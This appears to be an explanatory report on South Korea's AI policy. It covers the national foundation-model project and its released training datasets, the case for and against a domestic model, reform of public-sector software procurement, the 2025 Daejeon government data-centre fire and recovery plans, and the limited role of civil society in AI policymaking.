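Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A tokenizer, the system that splits text into tokens, tends to break Korean into more pieces if it was designed mainly for English, so the same message takes more computing. Korean developers can reduce the computing needed by designing their own tokenizers, and they also need enough good Korean text to train their models.

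On 27 August 2026 the government released 29 datasets that the five original teams had built during the first stage, according to Shin & Kim's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026). The datasets contain about 1.56 trillion tokens and cost 15 billion won of public money. They include text for the main stage of training, images, speech and examples for testing a model's safety. Anyone can get them from AI Hub, a public site, so the work of Naver Cloud and NC AI remains useful after their exit.

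Shin & Kim put this at enough, in theory, for a model of 70 to 80 billion parameters. The estimate fits a rule of thumb from research at DeepMind in 2022, which found that a fixed amount of computing goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter:

1.56 trillion ÷ 20 = 78 billion

Developers now usually train on far more data than the Korean release contains, because a small model trained on more data is cheaper to run than a large one. Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, ten times as many. The datasets would therefore make a good supplement to a larger collection, and they look cheap at less than half the cost of one team's GPUs for six months. Startups without a data team may gain the most.

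The data that would distinguish a Korean model from others is harder to get. At the news conference on 31 August, Ha suggested licences and revenue sharing for copyrighted work, so that authors and publishers would also gain from AI (최효경 and 안세준, 2026). Ha also wants to record what experienced factory workers know but have never written down, particularly at smaller regional firms whose skilled staff are close to retirement. Foreign competitors cannot collect that knowledge from the internet. Government documents are another possible source, if officials write them in machine-readable formats.

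### Whether Korea needs its own models

Many Koreans are content with foreign AI. ChatGPT had 23.45 million monthly users in Korea in April 2026, American models perform better and Chinese open-weight models are cheap, as 이 concedes in a later column that still defends the project. According to 서효빈 (2026), science minister Bae Kyung-hoon wrote in September that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models and that the project's next goal should be a model people choose at work.

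Ahn Cheol-soo, a conservative member of parliament and former software entrepreneur, thinks the government has the wrong priority. In an interview with The Asia Business Daily (2026), he argued that Korea has too little talent and capital to compete with the United States and China in general-purpose models. He said it should use existing models, including open ones, and focus on manufacturing, medicine and cultural content. As a precedent, he cited personal computers, where Korea never made its own DOS or Windows but Koreans built a word processor, the V3 antivirus program, Naver and Daum on top of them. Ahn Sung-won of the Software Policy Research Institute also recommends specialised models, for manufacturing and finance, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sungwon Ahn, Head of AI Research*.

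The comparison with Windows has some merit, and Park's 2025 edition also describes AI as a kind of operating system. It works well for open-weight models, which customers can run on their own machines as they did Windows, but badly for the best American models, because those run on their makers' servers and the makers can refuse service.

Ha emphasizes this difference most. Ha argued in August that models that are good at hacking make export controls more likely, and that a country without access to the best AI would fall behind in almost every industry. In June, Financial News quoted Bae, the minister, as saying that a country without its own AI must end up depending on somebody. Kang Min-gu, a lawyer and former senior judge, told 정현정 (2026) that the United States now treats the most advanced AI as a strategic asset comparable to nuclear weapons. Kang thinks the supply of such AI could stop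 at any time and for any reason, so Korea needs at least a minimum capability of its own.

The danger of losing access to American models is real, but it justifies less than advocates of a Korean model sometimes claim. If Washington blocked its best models, Korean firms could keep using Chinese open-weight models on their own servers. A Korean model of about the same quality, which is what Ryu hopes for, would add little at first, except in defence and other work where officials won't trust a Chinese model. It would matter to everybody if Chinese companies stopped publishing new versions. Korea would then need people who had recently trained a large model, and it couldn't produce them in a few months.

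Ahn accepts that Korea should keep core AI skills, so the dispute is mostly about how much to spend on them. The cut-off argument also applies to chips. Under an export ban, GPUs already in Korean data centres would keep working, but the next generation wouldn't arrive, and a Korean frontier model would grow outdated along with the hardware.

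## Changing how the government buys technology and makes AI policy

Park's complaint about Korea's latecomer habits is easiest to test by looking at ordinary procedures, such as how a ministry settles a policy or buys software. The 2025 edition of *AI Lecture* criticises how Korea makes policy, and the 2026 edition adds procurement and schooling.

### Asking before deciding

In the 2025 edition, Park begins the lecture on trustworthy AI with Germany, where a ministry can publish a green paper and then a white paper that sets out its policy.

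Germany's labour ministry did this for the future of work. The government had been promoting "Industry 4.0", a programme to digitise manufacturing, and people had started to ask what it would do to their jobs. On 22 April 2015 the ministry opened a dialogue called Work 4.0 with a green paper of 30 questions and a timetable for the white paper, according to a chapter on Germany from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training. The ministry asked, for instance, whether people would learn a new occupation at 50, and whether machines were taking work away or making room for new jobs. It discussed these questions with unions, employers, academics and the public, according to the ministry's *White Paper Work 4.0*.

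The white paper came out on 28 November 2016, 19 months after the green paper. In it, the ministry attributed changes at work to globalisation and demographic and cultural change, as well as digital technology (JCM, *ドイツにおける＂労働4・0＂ホワイト・ペーパー*, 2017). Korean officials could read about the process in Korean before it finished, because the Korea Labor Institute published an account in *독일의 인더스트리 4.0과 노동 4.0* (문, 2016).

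Korea's AI Action Plan took shape in a different order, with the strategy committee choosing the areas of work before there was a draft to comment on. The committee presented three policy goals and twelve areas of work at its launch in September 2025. It had a draft by November, after an overnight debate and talks with a council of vice ministers responsible for AI, according to 국가인공지능전략위원회.

Park's own criticism predates the Action Plan. According to recur, Park bluntly judges a Korean government green paper on page 273 of the 2025 edition and warns about falling behind in global competition, but recur doesn't say which green paper. The edition came out under Yoon, so Park was criticising Yoon's government or an earlier one. Park didn't make the comparison with the Action Plan.

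Park also chairs the Green Paper Forum, according to Asia Economy's *Taeung Park, Chairman of Noksuh Forum, to Give 'AI Lecture' in Jangseong*. This is probably why 김 calls Park "chair". It is unclear whether the forum has published a green paper. A private group could help by drafting questions that a ministry has failed to ask, but it couldn't make the ministry answer them.

### How the state buys software

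A Korean agency that wants a new system usually starts with a planning study, and a large project also needs a preliminary feasibility study. The agency then asks for a budget and writes a request for proposals listing the functions it wants. Officials estimate the price from function points, a count of what the software does for its users, such as the forms it accepts and the reports it produces. The winning bidder signs a fixed-price contract. At the end, the agency checks the software against the list, pays, and arranges maintenance, which mostly means repairing faults. Maru Kim (2025), in *AI-Ready?*, adds that the lowest bid tends to win and that agencies underfund the maintenance.

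This works for a payroll system, where the buyer can describe the right answer in advance, but works badly for AI because nobody knows how well a model will do on an agency's data until somebody tries it. 김숙경, a visiting professor at the university KAIST, argues that public AI projects still follow a fixed blueprint even though they depend heavily on data and need constant experiments.

Suppose a ministry wants AI to send each petition to the right department. The software takes in a petition and outputs the name of a department, so its function-point count is the same whether it is right 80 or 95 percent of the time. Citizens would notice the difference, but the last few points of accuracy can cost the supplier far more than the earlier ones, so a supplier paid a fixed price has every reason to stop at 80 percent.

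Delay makes this worse. Getting from planning to the start of the main project takes about four years, according to *기획부터 본사업까지 4년…낡은 조달 혁신 없인 '공공 AX' 성공없다* (최, 2026). An agency that began planning in August 2022 would have started the main project in August 2026 with a plan that predated ChatGPT.

김 says Park's 2026 edition offers alternatives for both procurement and schooling, but 김 doesn't describe them. The book appeared in March 2026 under Lee Jae-myung, although the purchasing rules it criticises predate his government. More detailed proposals came at a National Assembly debate on 10 August 2026. Lee Ju-hee, a member of parliament for the ruling Democratic Party, hosted the debate, and the trade association for IT service companies organised it.

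The main speaker, Kim Woo-je of Seoul National University of Science and Technology, wanted agencies to run a proof of concept, a small trial on real work, before signing the main contract, and to set targets for quality as well as functions. Kim also asked for a fast track through the budget, feasibility and tendering stages, new pricing rules, and money to retrain and improve a system after delivery. A company that worked honestly but missed its target in the trial would face lighter penalties, according to 남 (2026), in *[현장] 공공 AX 확산, 관건은 '제도'…AI 특성 맞는 발주·계약 체계 갖춰야*.

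The trial is the best of these ideas, since it lets an agency find out cheaply that something doesn't work. Forgiving honest failure is riskier, because the suppliers who organised the debate would benefit and an agency without expertise may struggle to tell an honest failure from a careless one. Son Kyung-ja, who chairs a council of public-sector buyers, listed that lack of expertise among the main problems and said that many large replacement projects end in lawsuits. The state could reduce the risk by capping spending on each trial, setting the test before the work starts, and publishing the results of failed trials.

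Officials from the interior and science ministries agreed with much of this but made few commitments. The interior ministry's official said the ministry needed to discuss budgets, fixed-price contracts and pricing with other ministries, and to study trials and honest failure further. The science ministry's official wanted more completed cases and cost data before designing new rules. That is a reasonable request, but agencies can't produce many such cases while the existing rules discourage them from trying. A temporary exemption for a few dozen trials would let them do so without first rewriting the law on state contracts, though Lee Ju-hee thought reform might have to begin with that law.

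The Public Procurement Service, the state's central purchasing agency, is developing criteria for AI products that cover performance, reliability, transparency and risk, according to OECD's *AI-Specific Evaluation Framework for Public Procurement in Korea*. It also aims to buy 2 trillion won of AI and other innovative products a year by 2028, about twice the 2024 level, according to MLex's *South Korea to increase public purchases of AI, other innovation goods* (2026). The new criteria could help agencies choose better products, but the spending target won't, and it could encourage agencies to buy things they don't need.

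School curricula have a similar delay, because officials decide what pupils will learn years in advance. The education ministry announced the current national curriculum in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out, and it reaches the last grades only in 2027. This delay is one way schooling could be at odds with AI, though Park may have others in mind. In the 2025 edition, Park's complaint about education mostly concerned universities.

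### The Daejeon fire

The fire at the government's data centre in Daejeon is an example of the harm old purchasing habits can do. On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from a fifth-floor server room to the basement, to keep them away from the computers, when one battery sparked. The room burned out, and all 709 government systems at the centre stopped.

Staff had 693 of the 709 systems running again by 14 November. They moved the other 16 to a centre in Daegu and restored the last of them on 30 December, 95 days after the fire. The cabinet approved 178 billion won from reserve funds for the recovery.

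The president ordered the strategy committee to redesign the whole system, and the committee set up a task force. It published its diagnosis and remedies in February 2026 as *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향*. The centre had opened in 2005 with a separate battery room in the basement, but after 2012 its managers put batteries in the server rooms. Rules for private data centres became stricter after a fire at SK C&C in 2022, but public data centres lagged behind. In June 2025, nearly 70 percent of the sites running the state's most important systems still had no separate battery room.

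The centre also had no system running live at two sites, which would have let one site carry on if the other failed. In March 2024, one agency asked for a backup system for a top-grade service. A month later, the centre replied that it couldn't build one until the government had settled its policy on such systems. The government still hadn't settled it when the fire broke out 17 months later.

The task force found that nobody was in overall charge. The centre ran the machines while each ministry ran its own software, and about 300 civil servants relied on some 1,000 contractors. Finance officials, who change posts regularly, lacked the expertise to examine IT budgets closely. These problems persisted under governments of both main parties, which fits Park's view that the state's habits cause them.

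The remedies begin with how long the public can do without each service:

| Grade | Example | Target for recovery | Method | Planned for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Resident registration | Within an hour | Two sites running at once | 2028 |
| A2 | Disease-control information | 3 to 12 hours | A second system on standby | 2029 |
| A3 | Official documents, budget accounts | 1 to 5 days | A live copy of the data | 2030 |
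| A4 | Agency websites, messengers | None set | Backups stored elsewhere | 2030 |

The grades matter because the methods differ greatly in price. For 2026, the government planned to spend 212 billion won on 13 systems with two live sites and 94 billion won on 121 systems with copied data. On average, a system with two live sites would cost about 16 billion won, roughly 20 times as much as one with copied data, at less than 0.8 billion.

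The committee also wants to close the Daejeon centre by 2030, require realistic recovery drills every year, and create a joint body under the science minister to review how agencies build and run their systems. Classified data would stay in government centres and the rest would move to private clouds. In a small procurement reform, about 50 systems were to move without the usual planning study in the second half of 2026.

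One member of the task force linked recovery times to purchasing. The interior ministry had proposed recovery times of up to 12 hours for systems on standby and five days for those with copied data. The member thought these targets were too slow for a cloud, where spare machines are already running. But they thought the targets would be hard to meet with older systems, because the state would have to buy new servers through its normal procedure before it could use the copied data.

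Moving to private clouds is a sensible way to get spare capacity, but it doesn't guarantee safety, as the SK C&C fire showed. Six of the seven industry members behind the advice also had a stake in it, because they worked for companies that run or supply cloud services, including Naver Cloud, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud. Park isn't among the 17 listed members, so the proposals shouldn't count as Park's.

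### AI in government offices

The strategy committee's public AX programme does more than repair old systems. The OECD surveyed 13 Korean public bodies in 2024 and found that eight used AI to improve their internal work, but none used it for procurement or financial management. In 2026 the government was running an "AI government lab", where agencies can quickly build working versions of their staff's ideas.

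The lab avoids the four-year wait, at least for small tools, but a tool that an official builds in a week can still expose personal data. 강성전 (2026), in *공공 AI 전환 본격화*, reports that IT companies that discussed the lab in September 2026 liked the speed but wanted security checks, infrastructure and common rules before a prototype became a public service. Lee Won-tae, who chairs the strategy committee's special committee on security, had made the same point in August, according to 방 (2026), in *공공AX 확산, 공통 보안기준 없으면 위험*.

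At an interior ministry forum on 25 November, Lee Hyo-ju of the Korea Institute of Public Administration proposed a seven-step guide to redesigning officials' work around AI. A consultant used private-sector examples, such as customer service and screening job applicants, to show how people and AI might divide the work, according to *AI 시대 일 잘하는 정부 만든다* (한정호, 2026). Unlike a customer, who can go to another company, somebody whom the state wrongly refuses a benefit has nowhere else to apply, which makes government harder than customer service in this respect.

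Administrative law scholars argued in September that officials must be able to explain decisions made with AI and that citizens must be able to challenge them (박종진, 2026, *공공·행정 AI 활용, 설명성 갖추고 이의제기 가능해야*). The government plans AI agents that offer people welfare benefits they haven't applied for. These agents could help people who don't know what they are entitled to, but those they overlook may never learn that there was a decision to challenge.

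Officials' files are a more ordinary obstacle. Korean offices have long used HWP, the format of a domestic word processor, and often lay out tables for printing. A program may extract every word but not which row each number belongs to. The newer HWPX format makes a document's structure easier for other software to read. An agency could require such a format in its contracts, which would help its own AI tools and companies collecting Korean text for training. Kim's account of the Korean problems in Park's 2026 edition doesn't mention file formats.

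### Who takes part

In June 2025, the month Lee took office, five civil society groups objected to his government's emphasis on promoting AI. They wanted rules on AI in law enforcement and other uses of public authority, measures against unemployment, and compensation for people whom AI harms, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025).

A year later Yeo-kyeong Chang, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights, argued that AI policy should be social policy as well as industrial policy. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation interview *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1. Who Does Technology Control?)* (2026), Chang said that the strategy committee had very few representatives of citizens and workers, that about 80 percent of its members were men, and that the science ministry ran it in practice. Chang also criticised the AI Basic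 Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, before Lee's presidency. Chang said the ministry had shut civil society out of the drafting and hadn't consulted the National Human Rights Commission about assessing AI's effects on basic rights.

Parliament moved quickly on a bill to promote data centres, which made it harder to raise objections. Chang's coalition learned of the bill only after a parliamentary committee had approved it, and parliament passed it within days. The committees responsible for the environment had no say, even though data centres can affect nearby communities.

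Chang's best example is the Action Plan's proposal to put AI care robots in the homes of old people. This could delay costly moves into nursing facilities and give the robotics industry customers, but Chang asks whether it would improve care. The welfare ministry submitted opinions on the plan, but Chang regards this step as little more than a formality. The robots may help, since a machine that detects a fall at night is better than nobody. But people who receive or provide care know things about it that engineers don't.

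Chang likens the government's approach to the way Korea grew in the 1970s and 1980s, when the country imported advanced technology and human rights suffered. Park mainly warns that the old model will stop working, whereas Chang objects that it harms people even when it works.

Park's call for deliberation answers part of Chang's criticism. A green paper on care could have asked old people, families and care workers what they needed before anybody chose robots. recur reports that Park values democratic debate as well as competitiveness, so his case for deliberation goes beyond choosing better technology. But a consultation doesn't change who makes the decision, and it matters which ministry runs it. Germany's labour ministry ran Work 4.0. If Korea's science ministry ran a consultation on care, it might ask only which robots to buy.

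The complaint from recur about thin policy advice matters most here. Praising Germany's procedure doesn't settle which Korean ministry should write the questions, whether unions must have a part, or whether officials must explain why they rejected an answer. Time is also a problem. A consultation as long as Germany's, started on the day the strategy committee launched, would have finished in April 2027, more than a third of the way through the period the committee's plan covers. The committee could instead have bought the GPUs without waiting and held a three- or four-month consultation on care robots.
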